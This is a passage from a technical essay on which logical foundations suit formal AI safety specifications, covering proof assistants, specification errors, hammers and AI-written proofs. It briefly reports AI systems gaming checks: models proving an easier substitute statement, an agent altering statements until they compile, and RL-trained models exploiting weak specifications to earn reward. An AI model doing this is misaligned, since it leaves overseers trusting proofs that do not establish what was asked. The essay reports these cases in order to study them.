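(s : State) → {a : Act // avail s a}
```

Choosing "repair" in W still fails, because the author would have to prove that repair is available there. This version can also express requirements that the first one can't, such as that the controller picks the same action in W and D. The author can compare the underlying members of `Act` and ignore the proofs. In the first version, the two actions have different types, so the equation isn't well formed, and no cast can help because W and D are different states.

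The result looks much like the HOL version with its set of available actions. Here, though, the type checker requires each action to come with a proof that it is available.

### Lean and Rocq in practice

Lean and Rocq have closely related logics but different conventions. Lean's standard library adds three axioms. The first makes two propositions equal if each implies the other, the second is for quotients, and the third is the axiom of choice, which produces a value from a proof that one exists. Together they imply the law of excluded middle, that every proposition is true or false. Brasca (2022) writes in *Maintenance of Lean's mathlib and the Liquid Tensor Experiment* that Mathlib is about classical mathematics by design and uses choice everywhere.

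Rocq has a tradition of constructive proof, which does not use the law of excluded middle. A constructive proof that every model in a class has a safe controller would contain a method for finding the controller, while a classical proof might not. This difference doesn't matter when proving a bound such as 0.004 for a given controller, because there is nothing to find. Rocq users can add classical axioms when they need them. Paulson thinks that the preoccupation with constructive proofs held Rocq back in mathematics and let Lean take its place there.

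Proof irrelevance holds automatically for all propositions in Lean. In Rocq, users usually assume it as an axiom or put their propositions in a special universe where it holds.

Lean and Rocq also differ in how they handle quotients. Suppose we want to treat two numbers as equal if they leave the same remainder when divided by 7. Lean can form a new type in which they are equal. To define a function on this type, the user gives a function on ordinary numbers and proves that it returns the same result for numbers with the same remainder. Rocq has no such construction built in, so its users often keep the original type and pair it with the equivalence relation. They must then repeatedly prove that functions respect the relation, a problem they call "setoid hell".

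Rocq makes more use of computation inside the logic. Georges Gonthier's 2005 proof of the four colour theorem, for example, has Rocq run a verified program over hundreds of map configurations. In Lean, axioms can block such computation. One example in Lean's documentation casts the number 0 using a proof that two functions are equal. The result no longer reduces to 0 inside the logic, although the compiled program still prints 0. Axioms that appear only in proofs don't stop a Lean program from running, because the compiler discards proofs. If a definition uses the axiom of choice to produce data, however, the author must mark it as noncomputable.

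### Structures as ordinary values

Dependent types are at their most useful when a specification is about whole structures. A general decision process can be a single value that contains its own state type:

```
structure DecisionProcess where
  State  : Type
  Action : State → Type
  step   : (s : State) → Action s → State → ℝ
  -- further fields: finitely many states,
  -- and proofs that the probabilities are valid
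```

The type `DecisionProcess` belongs to `Type 1`, because one of its fields can be any member of `Type`. A formula can begin with "for every `M : DecisionProcess`", and one model class can contain both the three-state machine and a water tank with a thousand levels. In HOL, the author would first have to put the states of both systems into a common type.

*CertRL* (Vajjha, Shinnar and colleagues, 2020) uses this approach in Rocq. They prove that two standard algorithms for finding a good controller converge to an optimal one. They also define a small grid world in which a turtle has a 1/4 probability of moving in the opposite direction to the one it chose. Once they show that the grid world is a member of their type of Markov decision processes, all their general theorems apply to it. Some of their proofs rely on classical reasoning and on an axiom that two functions are equal if they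 give the same output for every input.

### The Liquid Tensor Experiment

The most famous test of dependent types on modern mathematics began in December 2020, when the mathematician Peter Scholze publicly asked for a computer check of one of his own theorems. He and Dustin Clausen were developing condensed mathematics, which replaces topological spaces with objects that behave better in algebra. The theorem is:

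```
Extⁱ(M_p′(S), V) = 0   for all i ≥ 1
```

Here 0 < p′ < p ≤ 1, S is a limit of finite sets, M_p′(S) is a space of measures on S, and V is a kind of complete vector space. Roughly, the Ext groups describe the non-trivial ways to combine the two spaces into larger objects, and the theorem is that none exist.

In *Liquid tensor experiment*, Scholze explains that the use of condensed mathematics in real analysis depends on this result. He had spent much of 2019 obsessed with the proof, and he thought nobody else had dared to look at the details. People would use the theorem as a black box, so an error might never be noticed. He also knew he could be persuasive when wrong, because he had twice received full marks for incorrect solutions in selection exams for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

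Johan Commelin led the project in Lean. The team first targeted a technical theorem that Scholze regarded as a sufficient stepping stone, and announced its proof in June 2021. *Completion of the Liquid Tensor Experiment* (Commelin, 2022) reports that the team finished the whole theorem on 14 July 2022, about a year and a half after the challenge. The code contained 2,360 definitions in roughly 91,000 lines. Lean's developers report that the proof needed only minor corrections, and that the team verified and simplified it without fully understanding it.

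In the Lean community's account of the project, the final theorem begins with `S : Profinite.{1}`, where the 1 is a universe level. The single variable `S` stands for the set and all its structure, so the formal statement looks much like Scholze's.

It is harder to tell how much of the success was due to dependent types. According to *lean liquid*, the project's code repository, the work could not have started without a large library of classical mathematics. The team therefore chose Lean 3 over Lean 4, which had the same type theory but not yet the library.

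### Programs and proofs in one language

Lean and Rocq are also programming languages, so a team can write a program and prove theorems about it in the same language. seL4 is written in C, so its team had to define the meaning of C inside Isabelle/HOL.

CompCert, a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and colleagues wrote mostly in Rocq, is the best-known example. Rocq translates the compiler into OCaml, an ordinary programming language, so that it can run. The main theorem covers source programs that avoid operations whose results C leaves undefined. If CompCert compiles such a program successfully, the compiled code does only what the source program allows. A proof about the source program therefore carries over to the assembly code, the lowest level the theorem covers.

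Some parts of CompCert don't need their own proof because a verified checker accepts or rejects their output. For example, unverified code proposes which values to keep in the processor's registers, and the checker verifies that assignment. The same arrangement would suit an AI system whose proposals are easier to check than to produce.

In 2011 John Regehr's group at the University of Utah tested many C compilers on random programs. It found errors in the optimising stages of every compiler except CompCert, and the few errors it found in CompCert were all in unverified code. This is good evidence for verification but weaker evidence for dependent types, because CakeML, another verified compiler, is built in HOL4, which uses simple type theory.

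A mathematical library in the same language helps when a program's correctness depends on mathematics. SampCert, which Amazon uses to protect privacy in data analysis, draws random numbers from particular distributions. According to Lean's developers, its correctness proofs use Fourier analysis and a theorem from Mathlib. Amazon runs code produced by a special extractor, which users have to trust.

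AI systems now also write such programs and proofs. One general-purpose AI converted the compression library zlib to Lean and proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original. ImperialViolet describes a smaller decompressor, for which several language models needed about 20 minutes to prove that its decoding tables are well formed. The decompressor was ten times slower than the standard one.

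### Whether dependent types make proofs nicer

Paulson objects that nobody has shown that dependent types give nicer proofs. The best replies date from 2020, before he wrote this. In the discussion after Gross's question, Avigad warned that dependent types bring many headaches, but he called some form of them useful and "possibly indispensable" for mathematics. He argued that mathematicians constantly work with structures that depend on parameters, and with maps between them, and that any reasonable system has to support this.

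Buzzard argued in the same discussion that master's-level algebraic geometry would be too inconvenient without dependent types. But he admitted that this was a guess and that only comparable libraries in all the systems could settle the question. The later Isabelle proof about schemes showed that HOL can handle more of this subject than he expected. *In Further Praise of Dependent Types* (2020) reports that he has also said mathematicians use dependent types without knowing it.

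Others preferred type theory for more practical reasons. One user of both Agda and Isabelle/ZF found it frustrating to restate typing information as hypotheses in every lemma in Isabelle/ZF, which is based on set theory. Thorsten Altenkirch argued that types hide encodings. In set theory, the union of {0, 1} and {0, 1, 2, 3} has four elements. If we replace {0, 1} with another two-element set, {true, false}, the union may have six, depending on how we encode the truth values.

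None of these replies shows that dependent types make proofs nicer, and in Elhage's vector example they make them worse. The better argument for using them in safety specifications is that they improve the statements, which people have to read. In the three-state machine, dependent types removed the need for a hypothesis whose omission would have made a false claim provable. The subtype version keeps this advantage and needs few casts, so a specification's author can get most of the benefit without indexed types, which cause the most trouble.

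## How a specification can pass the checker and still be wrong

A proof assistant cannot check whether a formal statement is the one its author meant, so it does not catch errors such as the omission of `policy avail π`. *Intent Formalization*, a 2026 paper on AI-generated code, describes this problem as the main bottleneck, because only the user can judge whether a specification is right. The choice of foundation prevents some of these errors and has no effect on others.

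### Division by zero and the silent alarm

Suppose the three-state machine gets an alarm, which should sound when the machine degrades so that somebody can step in. The engineers want to guarantee that harm rarely follows an alarm:

```
P(harm | alarm) ≤ 0.01
    where P(harm | alarm) = P(harm ∧ alarm) / P(alarm)
```

But somebody forgot to connect the alarm, so it never sounds. Both probabilities in the fraction are therefore zero, and the claim depends on the value of 0/0.

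For real numbers, Isabelle/HOL and Lean's Mathlib define x/0 as 0. The fraction is then 0 and the claim is a theorem, so a system with its alarm disconnected meets the specification. The convention causes no contradiction, because the law x · (1/x) = 1 still requires x ≠ 0. It also saves work, because (a + b)/c = a/c + b/c holds even for c = 0 and can be used without first proving that c isn't zero.

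Lamport and Paulson leave 1/0 unspecified. In their set theory it might be √2 or the set of all real numbers. They leave 0/0 unspecified too, so the engineers can prove neither the claim about the alarm nor its negation, and they will probably discover the loose wire while trying. Higher-order logic can also leave 1/0 unspecified, but its type system requires 1/0 to be a real number. Lamport and Paulson point out that this could in principle let somebody prove that an algorithm that divides by zero is correct, but they say it seldom matters in practice.

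PVS, which adds predicate subtypes to higher-order logic, accepts a division only with a proof that the divisor is not zero. Here the author would have to prove P(alarm) ≠ 0, which is false, so the specification needs a repair. There are two obvious ones:

```
P(alarm) ≠ 0 ⇒ P(harm | alarm) ≤ 0.01
P(alarm) ≠ 0 ∧ P(harm | alarm) ≤ 0.01
```

The versions with ⇒ and ∧ both pass the type check, because PVS assumes the left-hand side when it checks the right. With the alarm disconnected, the version with ⇒ is true and the version with ∧ is false. An author who only wants to remove the error message may well choose ⇒, which is no better than setting x/0 to 0. Even the version with ∧ allows an alarm that almost never sounds. It would be better to add a bound on P(harm ∧ ¬alarm), the probability of harm without an alarm, which involves no division.

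Library designers chose these conventions, which don't follow from the foundations. Lean's library could require a proof that the divisor is nonzero for every division, as it requires a proof that the index is in bounds for `l[i]`, and a set theorist could define x/0 as 0.

### Other invented values

In Isabelle/HOL and Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 100 − 130 = 0. Suppose a specification for the water tank measures everything in whole litres and requires `capacity − level ≥ 0`. If both quantities are natural numbers, this holds even while the tank overflows. Lamport and Paulson describe declaring 1 − 2 to be a natural number as "a way of pretending the problem doesn't exist". With ordinary subtraction in set theory, 100 − 130 would be −30 and the requirement would fail.

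Mathlib also defines the inverse of a matrix that has no inverse as the zero matrix. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, asked an AI agent to formalise the statement that a non-empty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. The textbook statement is meant for invertible matrices. In the agent's version, the set that contains only the zero matrix meets every condition but lacks the identity, so the statement is false. This kind of error does less damage than the silent alarm, because nobody can prove the false statement.

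In *AuXSpec*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) train language models to write program specifications in Lean. One of their prompts bans operations that return an answer where none exists, including truncated subtraction and the list index `xs[i]!`. The prompt's stated reason is that such an operation "makes a different specification, not a false one".

### A topology with points outside the space

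A missing constraint can also change a definition. Bryant, Huerta y Munive and colleagues (2026), in *Munkres' General Topology Autoformalized in Isabelle/HOL*, had language models formalise the seven chapters on general topology in a textbook and then reviewed the result by hand. A topology on a set X is a collection T of subsets of X, called open sets, that contains the empty set and X and is closed under unions and finite intersections. The models' definition, `is_topology_on X T`, never requires the open sets to be subsets of X. If X is {0}, it accepts

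```
T = { {}, {0}, {1}, {0, 1} }
```

even though 1 is not in the space.

The definition lets {1} in because it lacks the condition T ⊆ Pow(X), which restricts T to subsets of X. The textbook states this condition in the words "collection of subsets of X" and not among its numbered axioms, so a translator who goes through the axioms one by one could easily miss it. The reviewers instead trace the error to a convention in Isabelle, where the intersection of no sets is the whole type, because every element is trivially in all of them. The rule about finite intersections therefore has to exclude the empty family, or the whole type would have to be open, but this exclusion doesn't let {1} in.

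No theorem turned out to be false. Bryant and colleagues credit the theorems' explicit `is_topology_on` assumptions, but these can't supply a condition that `is_topology_on` itself lacks. Where the weak definition appears matters more. It is harmless as an assumption, since the theorem then covers every real topology and some other collections too, but when a theorem concludes "this collection is a topology", it proves less than a reader would expect.

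The same is true of safety claims. Defining the model class too broadly makes the bound harder to prove, but the bound still covers the real system. The proof may cover a dangerous system, however, if the definition of acceptable behaviour is too broad. Auditors should therefore look for unnecessary conditions in the world model and missing ones in the specification. Such a missing condition led to the false bound of 0.001 in the HOL version of the machine.

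A dependent type could have excluded the topology error. Lean can turn the set X into a type and give T the type `Set (Set X)`, so that every open set consists of elements of X. HOL can't do this because it has no types that depend on a variable X. But if the space is a whole type, Isabelle's own type class for topologies gives the same protection with simple types. The language models used carrier sets instead. If they had done the same in Lean, declaring X as a set of natural numbers and T as a collection of such sets, Lean would have accepted the faulty definition.

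Types would not have helped with the theorem statements that the reviewers found incomplete. One covers products of only two compact spaces, when it should cover any finite number. Another omits the condition that all but finitely many factors must be the whole space, which distinguishes the product topology from the box topology. The formal "Lemma 23.1" only unfolds the definition of connectedness, whereas the textbook's lemma gives a criterion for connected subspaces. All of these have valid proofs, and anyone who relied on the labels would think that the textbook's results had been proved. The reviewers read three of the seven chapters in detail and only sampled the others, so there may be more incomplete statements.

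### Assumptions that nothing satisfies

Anything follows from a contradiction. Suppose the engineer swaps the two limits on p:

```
∀p q. 0.02 ≤ p ∧ p ≤ 0.01 ∧ 0.05 ≤ q ∧ q ≤ 0.10 ⟶
      harm (T p q) C {H} 3 W ≤ 0
```

No number is both at least 0.02 and at most 0.01, so the model class is empty and even a bound of zero is provable. All three foundations accept this. HOL gives some protection if the author defines the range of p as a new type, because HOL requires a proof that the new type has at least one member, and the author will be unable to give one. Lean allows empty types, so the subtype `{p : ℝ // 0.02 ≤ p ∧ p ≤ 0.01}` raises no error.

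Real cases are harder to see. *Formal Conjectures* (Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a large collection of mathematical problems stated in Lean. One definition, meant to pick out polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, required the coefficient of xⁱ to be odd for every natural number i. In Mathlib, a polynomial has coefficient 0 for every power above its degree, and 0 is even. No polynomial met the definition, so every theorem that assumed it would have been trivially true.

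Wang and colleagues found a specification containing the clause `∀ i, i < n → A ↔ B`, which a person reads as "for every i below n, A holds exactly when B does". Lean groups it as `(i < n → A) ↔ B`, and as a result no program could meet the specification. A human reviewer had missed the error, and it was found only when somebody tried to prove a theorem about the specification.

Lamport and Paulson recommend building new data structures explicitly from sets and functions, unless they already have a well-established list of axioms. People who write their own axioms easily make them inconsistent or incomplete. An explicit construction can't be contradictory, though it can still define the wrong structure.

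### How often statements miss their meaning

A language model may also replace a problem with an easier one and prove that instead, as Jones (2026) warns in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*. A tool such as Lean's comparator will catch the substitution if a person has fixed the statement in advance, but not if the model writes the statement too, because then there is nothing to compare it with.

Zhang and colleagues measured how often Lean code compiles but misstates the original, using 227 statements from university textbooks. Their agent, based on GPT-5.2, produced code that compiled for 87.2 per cent of them, but two other language-model runs acting as judges accepted only 57.7 per cent as faithful. Human reviewers confirmed most of the rejections, finding real errors in 23.8 per cent of all the statements. Showing the agent its compiler errors raised the share that compiled by 49 percentage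 points, but the judges rejected the code that made up 22 of those points. The agent had often lost the meaning of the original statement while repairing the code to make it compile.

Newer models did much better. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, working without any tools, wrote translations that compiled for about 95 per cent of the statements. GPT-5.2, the judge, rejected 54 of their translations, but two newer models reviewed those 54 more closely and found real errors in only four. The true error rate is probably far below the older agent's, but it is unknown because nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted and because Opus 5.5 was one of the two reviewers.

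Experts make these mistakes too. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) spent ten months formalising the main theorems of 50 research papers by hand and reviewed each one. AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of the formalisations. In another seven cases, the published theorem was itself false because it lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one.

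These figures are all for Lean, so they don't show whether another foundation would do better. The best clue comes from Firsching and colleagues, who classified 291 errors that contributors had fixed in their collection. About 38 per cent came from the way Lean reads notation or represents numbers and operations, which another system might handle differently. Another 48 per cent were mistranslations, such as a wrong quantifier or a missing hypothesis, and most of these could happen in any foundation. Safety specifications may well have more errors than mathematics, because a textbook theorem already has a fairly precise meaning before anyone formalises it, whereas "harm" does not.

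### Ways to catch the errors

The cheapest defence is to prove small theorems whose truth is obvious if the definitions are right. Firsching and colleagues encourage this for every new definition, and such tests and basic facts make up more than a third of their collection. For the three-state machine, one could prove that:

- the model class contains the pair p = 0.015, q = 0.075;
- the alarm has a positive probability of sounding in every model;
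- a terrible machine with p = q = 0.5 has a 37.5 per cent chance of harm within three steps.

The first theorem would expose the swapped limits, and the second would expose the disconnected alarm. The third would fail if a mistake made `harm` always zero.

Another defence is to run the specification on examples. Wang and colleagues pair each specification with a version that a computer can evaluate, then test it on right and wrong answers. The most useful tests are near misses. For instance, if an input must lie between 1 and 8, testing 9 will reveal a missing upper limit. Random tests are weaker. Experts reviewed 100 specifications that had passed all the automatic checks and found that ten wrongly omitted a restriction on the inputs. Random inputs had rarely come near the missing limits. These omissions are a safer kind of error, because the specification then covers more inputs than it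 needs to.

One can also run an automatic prover on both the statement and its negation. A surprisingly easy proof is as much a reason to suspect the statement as a disproof is. Firsching and colleagues regularly use Google DeepMind's AlphaProof this way, and mostly find faulty statements.

A second formalisation can reveal an error if it disagrees with the first. Wang and colleagues tried to prove that the two versions of each specification were equivalent, which exposed errors in 31 of 3,037 problems that had passed every test. But in the 300 problems that a person also reviewed, nine specifications were wrong even though the equivalence proof had succeeded. The second version had been written to match the first, so it contained the same misunderstanding. A separate author who worked only from the informal requirements would be a better check. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification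 and Repair* (2026) describes a less laborious method, which translates formal traffic and wildlife rules back into words and checks whether the meaning has stayed the same. In a sample of 25 rules, a human annotator's judgements broadly agreed with this check, but the annotator was one of the paper's authors.

Somebody has to read the specification, so it should stay close to the informal text. *Fyan* (2026) describes a system for formalising whole documents. The system accepts a statement only if it differs from the source by no more than "conversions a reader sees at a glance". When its developers applied this rule to a benchmark of 300 statements, they relabelled 56 from consistent to inconsistent. They prefer false alarms to missed errors because a false alarm requires only one more round of translation.

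Dependent types can make statements shorter by attaching properties to types, but part of the meaning then no longer appears in the statement itself. Zhang and colleagues asked three people to judge a Lean formalization of the claim that a certain map is an injective homomorphism, meaning that it preserves multiplication and sends different elements to different elements. The Lean statement included only injectivity, because the map's type already guaranteed that it preserves multiplication. Both language-model judges gave the formalization full marks, but two of the three people rejected it.

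## Proof automation in the three foundations

A correct specification still needs a proof, and even an easy proof has many small steps that are tedious to write out. Proof assistants therefore include automation for such steps, and the foundation affects how well it works. Language models can now write whole proofs, which may make this difference less important.

### How a hammer works

A hammer is a tool that sends a proof goal to external automatic provers and rebuilds their answer inside the proof assistant. The best known is Isabelle's Sledgehammer, which Amazon used for its Nitro Isolation Engine. *Hammering with Vampire in Lean* (Bodingbauer and Kovács, 2026) presents Vampire-Hammer, a new hammer for Lean named after the external prover Vampire.

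One of their examples comes from group theory. If every square in a group commutes with every element, then so does every product of the form aba⁻¹b⁻¹. The proof by hand depends on spotting that

```
aba⁻¹b⁻¹ = a² · (a⁻¹b)² · (b⁻¹)²
```

With Vampire-Hammer, the user types the single word `vampire` and the tool finds a proof.

A hammer first chooses facts that might help prove the goal. Lean's Mathlib has hundreds of thousands of theorems, too many for a prover to search effectively. *Premise Selection for a Lean Hammer* (Zhu, Clune et al., 2025) uses a neural network to choose the facts. The hammer then translates the goal and the chosen facts into first-order or higher-order logic, depending on which the external prover accepts.

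The prover usually works by contradiction. The hammer adds the negation of the goal to the facts, and the prover derives consequences until two of them conflict. Suppose the goal is that the run-and-repair controller C picks an available action in state W, and a known fact is that C picks an available action in every state. The negated goal is that C's action in W is not available. Applying the known fact to W contradicts this, so the goal is true. In first-order logic, a systematic search will eventually find a contradiction if there is one, but it may run forever if there isn't, so hammers have a time limit.

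The last step is to rebuild the proof inside the proof assistant. Vampire-Hammer replays Vampire's proof by turning each step into a small lemma in Lean. Vampire used to reorder parts of formulas without recording it, which made some steps hard to replay, so Bodingbauer and Kovács extended it to output every reordering. If the tool has no method for replaying a step, it tries `grind`, a general-purpose Lean tactic. Lean's proof kernel checks the result, so nobody has to trust Vampire or the translation.

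Replaying an external proof is harder in Rocq because proof by contradiction relies on the law of excluded middle, which Rocq's logic does not include. *Goal Translation for a Hammer for Coq (Extended Abstract)* (2016) describes a hammer that uses information from the external proof to search for a new proof inside Rocq.

### What richer types cost in translation

Simple type theory is the closest of the three foundations to what external provers accept. A goal from Isabelle/HOL needs little change if the prover supports higher-order logic. First-order logic has no function variables, so a translation to it must write `π s`, the action that controller π picks in state s, as something like `app(π, s)`. It must also name every λ-expression and add an equation that defines it. These changes make the problem longer but preserve its meaning.

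Set theory is first-order, so its formulas need hardly any translation. But the prover must also establish membership conditions such as x + 1 ∈ ℝ. The TLA+ Proof System infers types so that SMT solvers, which are automatic provers that handle arithmetic, have fewer of these conditions to prove.

Dependent type theory takes the most work. *Lean-auto* (Qian, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes the translator that Vampire-Hammer uses. The translator reduces Lean's language to a simpler dependent type theory, then converts that to higher-order logic by replacing general theorems with particular instances. In the three-state machine, `Action .W`, `Action .D` and `Action .H` would become three unrelated simple types, so a theorem about every state s and every member of `Action s` would need a separate copy for each state. A theorem about vectors of every length would need infinitely many copies,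 so a translator has to choose which ones to include. If it leaves out one that the proof needs, the prover fails even though the goal is true and perhaps easy to prove.

Empty types cause a different problem. Vampire assumes that every type has a member, but Lean allows the empty type `{p : ℝ // 0.02 ≤ p ∧ p ≤ 0.01}` from the previous section. From "every p of this type is safe", Vampire could conclude that some p is safe, which is false because there is no p. If Vampire-Hammer can't find a member of a type, it runs Vampire anyway and checks whether the proof used the assumption. If so, it tries to prove the goal when the type is empty, then combines the two proofs.

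Translating to first-order logic can lose information that higher-order logic would keep, but Vampire's first-order search is more mature. On a single processor thread, Vampire-Hammer therefore spends the first fifth of its time on higher-order search and then switches to first-order search. Each search finds proofs that the other misses.

### How often hammers succeed

Hammers reached dependent type theory late. By 2016, Isabelle/HOL, HOL Light, HOL4 and the set-theoretic system Mizar already had robust hammers, while Rocq's was new. Zhu and colleagues describe their 2025 hammer as the first for Lean that works across all subjects. One reason for the delay is probably that dependent type theory is difficult to translate, though Lean 4 is also much younger than Isabelle.

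Bodingbauer and Kovács tested Vampire-Hammer on 196,083 theorems from Mathlib, with a limit of ten seconds each. It proved 96,289 (49 per cent). Together, it and five other automatic tools for Lean proved 124,854 (64 per cent), including 21,158 that only Vampire-Hammer proved. Lean therefore now has strong automation, even though it is based on dependent type theory.

However, the test was easier than everyday use. Every tool received the facts used in the original human proof, so none had to search the library for them. The tools could also use rules already registered in Mathlib, and sometimes an earlier theorem was nearly identical to the goal. A user with a new safety claim has no original proof to take facts from, and would probably see a lower success rate.

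### Program verifiers built around a solver

Dafny and Verus use automatic provers more directly. Dafny is a programming language with specifications built in, and Verus adds specifications to Rust programs. The programmer states what must be true before and after each function runs. The tool works out which logical conditions would ensure that the function meets its specification and sends them to an SMT solver.

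Here is a Dafny program that lets n litres out of a tank, one at a time:

```
method Drain(level: nat, n: nat) returns (r: nat)
  requires n <= level
  ensures  r == level - n
{
  r := level;
  var i := 0;
  while i < n
    invariant i <= n && r == level - i
  { r := r - 1; i := i + 1; }
}
```

Dafny checks that the invariant holds when i is 0, that each iteration preserves it, and that it implies `r == level - n` when the loop ends. These conditions involve only addition, subtraction and comparison, which SMT solvers handle well, so the programmer writes no proof beyond the invariant. If the programmer leaves out `requires n <= level`, Dafny reports an error, because r could drop below zero.

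*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) describes a trade-off in which more automation makes proofs faster to write but limits what they can express. The three-state machine would still fit within these limits, because its bound reduces to an inequality between polynomials, which an SMT solver can often prove. But a tank with random inflow in continuous time needs measure theory, which is well beyond what these solvers support. Dafny and Verus also don't rebuild the solver's proof for a small proof kernel to check, so users have to trust the solver and the program that generates the verification conditions.

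### The vericoding benchmark

*A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg et al., September 2025) compares how well language models write verified programs in Dafny, Verus and Lean. Vericoding means giving a model a formal specification and asking for a program and a proof that the program meets it. The benchmark has 12,504 specifications, some from earlier benchmarks and some from the documentation of mathematical software. Language models translated many of them from one language to another.

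Each model usually had five attempts at a task and saw the checker's error messages after each failure. The test harness rejected known tricks, such as Lean's `sorry`, which stands in for a missing proof. The main results count a task as solved if any of nine models solved it. The table shows some of the task sets:

| Tasks solved by at least one model | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| NumPy functions, simple specifications | 75.9% | 37.9% | 52.5% |
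| NumPy functions, Hoare triples | 77.9% | 55.8% | 7.6% |
| HumanEval programming exercises | 93.2% | 26.1% | 8.1% |
| Arithmetic on very large numbers | 48.4% | 4.8% | 12.9% |
| All tasks in the main comparison | 82.2% | 44.3% | 26.8% |

Differences other than the use of solvers or dependent types could explain much of why AI models scored lower in Lean than in Dafny and Verus. Dafny and Verus both rely on SMT solvers, yet their scores are 38 points apart, while those of Verus and Lean are only 17 or 18 points apart. Bursuc and colleagues attribute Verus's lower score partly to Rust's machine integers, which can overflow, and to the small amount of Verus code available for training. They think Lean did badly mostly because models had trained on Lean for mathematics and not for programs. A person using Lean also sees the state of the proof after every step, whereas the models saw it only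 five times.

The tasks differed too. The Lean versions of the HumanEval exercises came from a separate benchmark, CLEVER, with its own specifications. A quarter of the Lean tasks used Hoare triples, which state a program together with the conditions that should hold before and after it runs, and the Lean feature for proving them was new. Without these tasks, Lean's score would rise from 27 to about 33 per cent. Bursuc and colleagues also inspected a sample of successful solutions and found that about 9 per cent of the specifications were too weak and another 15 per cent were badly translated.

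Tan wrote a program that splits a Lean task into smaller goals and repairs failed proofs. With the same language model, the program raised the success rate on a small set of vericoding tasks from 46.2 to 69.2 per cent. Tan also trained models to write Dafny, rewarding them whenever the verifier accepted their code. The average reward rose from 2.2 to 58.1 per cent, partly because the models learned to exploit weak specifications. After Tan removed the faulty tasks and let models revise their answers, training raised the pass rate from 9.7 to only 31.1 per cent.

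By November 2026, AI could verify real systems in Lean. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used a team of AI agents to prove security properties of the code behind Signal, the encrypted messaging app. The proofs are about the machine code that runs, and one property is that stealing today's keys does not reveal past messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean. To rely on the proofs, people have to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and definitions of how the processor behaves.

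### Why language models learned Lean

GPT-f, an early neural prover, worked in Metamath, whose explicit proof format was easy for a neural network to learn from. According to Jiang and colleagues, 23 of GPT-f's proofs entered Metamath's main library because they were shorter than the existing ones. Early work on translating informal mathematics with large language models used Isabelle. The reported results for later provers such as DeepSeek-Prover, Goedel-Prover and Seed-Prover are all in Lean.

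Lean probably leads more because teams keep building on earlier work in it than because of its logic. Goedel-Prover's developers started from every proof in Mathlib. A model trained this way produces new proofs, Lean checks them, and the correct ones become more training data. Each new benchmark in Lean gives other teams a reason to use Lean. The number of theorems available can't be the whole explanation, because an Isabelle dataset from 2021 has 183,000, nearly twice as many as LeanDojo, a well-known Lean dataset from 2023.

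The choice of foundation depends on whether this skill carries over. In *Growing an Agent/Prover Interface*, Viennot, Baudart and Lelarge (2026) tested four general-purpose models on 244 high-school competition problems in Rocq, allowing five minutes per problem. GPT-5.6 Terra did best, solving 88 per cent. Seed-Prover had solved 99.6 per cent of a similar collection in Lean in 2025, but it was a specialised system, so the difference doesn't show that Rocq is at a disadvantage.

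The tools that connected the model to Rocq made a large difference. GPT-5.6 Terra solved 54 per cent when it could only compile a file. It did better with an interface that let it try single steps, undo them and see what remained to be proved. Another language model had designed this interface by trial and error. Viennot and colleagues also tried giving the agents hints about their "Lean-isms", but this gained only seven proofs in 120 attempts and lost five others.

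Coding agents need more support with less common libraries, which rarely appear in training data. In *Megrez*, Xu and Yu (2026) had a general coding agent work with a Rocq topology library built on Morse–Kelley set theory, which resembles ZFC but also has classes, which may be too large to be sets. They therefore built a searchable map of the library's 3,894 definitions and theorems. The agent also had to prove side conditions that a textbook leaves out, such as that a class is small enough to be a set. People and the agent together proved results as advanced as Brouwer's fixed-point theorem in two dimensions.

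Research tools for smaller systems can also be fragile. *ProsaBuddy* (2026) compares Rocq agents on 24 lemmas about scheduling computer tasks. One competing tool needed new code to work with the current version of Rocq, and another failed on every task in the test environment. An organisation choosing a less popular foundation may have to build some of its own tools, even if the models adapt to the logic.

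### Proofs for 123 software libraries

The largest AI verification project so far used Rocq rather than Lean. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic and its partner Theorem report that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

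The team avoided writing most of the specifications from scratch by starting from fuzz tests, which run a library on huge numbers of generated inputs and watch for crashes. A fuzz test can cover only some inputs. The team turned each test into a claim about all inputs up to a certain size, which has roughly this form:

```
∀ input. size(input) < 64 MB ⟶
    the program exits normally on input
```

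A program exits normally if it does not crash, misuse memory or fail one of its own internal checks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs cover 239 fuzz tests compiled for RISC-V processors. They assume a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory and rely on a model of how Linux behaves. The work took a few weeks.

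Claude also patched bugs, some of which had gone undetected for years. But the proofs don't establish that the libraries are correct, because a library that returns the wrong answer without crashing would satisfy the claim unless the fuzz test checked the answer. They also don't cover functions that no fuzz test reaches. For safety specifications, the method works best where engineers already have tests that detect bad behaviour, because a proof can extend those tests from particular inputs to all inputs.

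The project is also weak evidence for dependent types, because HOL can express claims about compiled code just as well. Later work on seL4 extended the kernel's guarantees from its C code to the compiled code on some processors.

### Whether built-in automation still matters

In *Prediction* (December 2025), the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann argues that AI will make formal verification mainstream. He says it doesn't matter if a language model invents nonsense, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. If so, weak automation would take up machine time instead of human time, and a team could choose the foundation that makes its specifications clearest.

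Rocq and Lean got hammers later than Isabelle, yet AI has written millions of lines of proof in both. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days for a complete proof of the theorem. A team that can afford this much computing no longer needs to rule out a foundation because its proofs take too much human labour.

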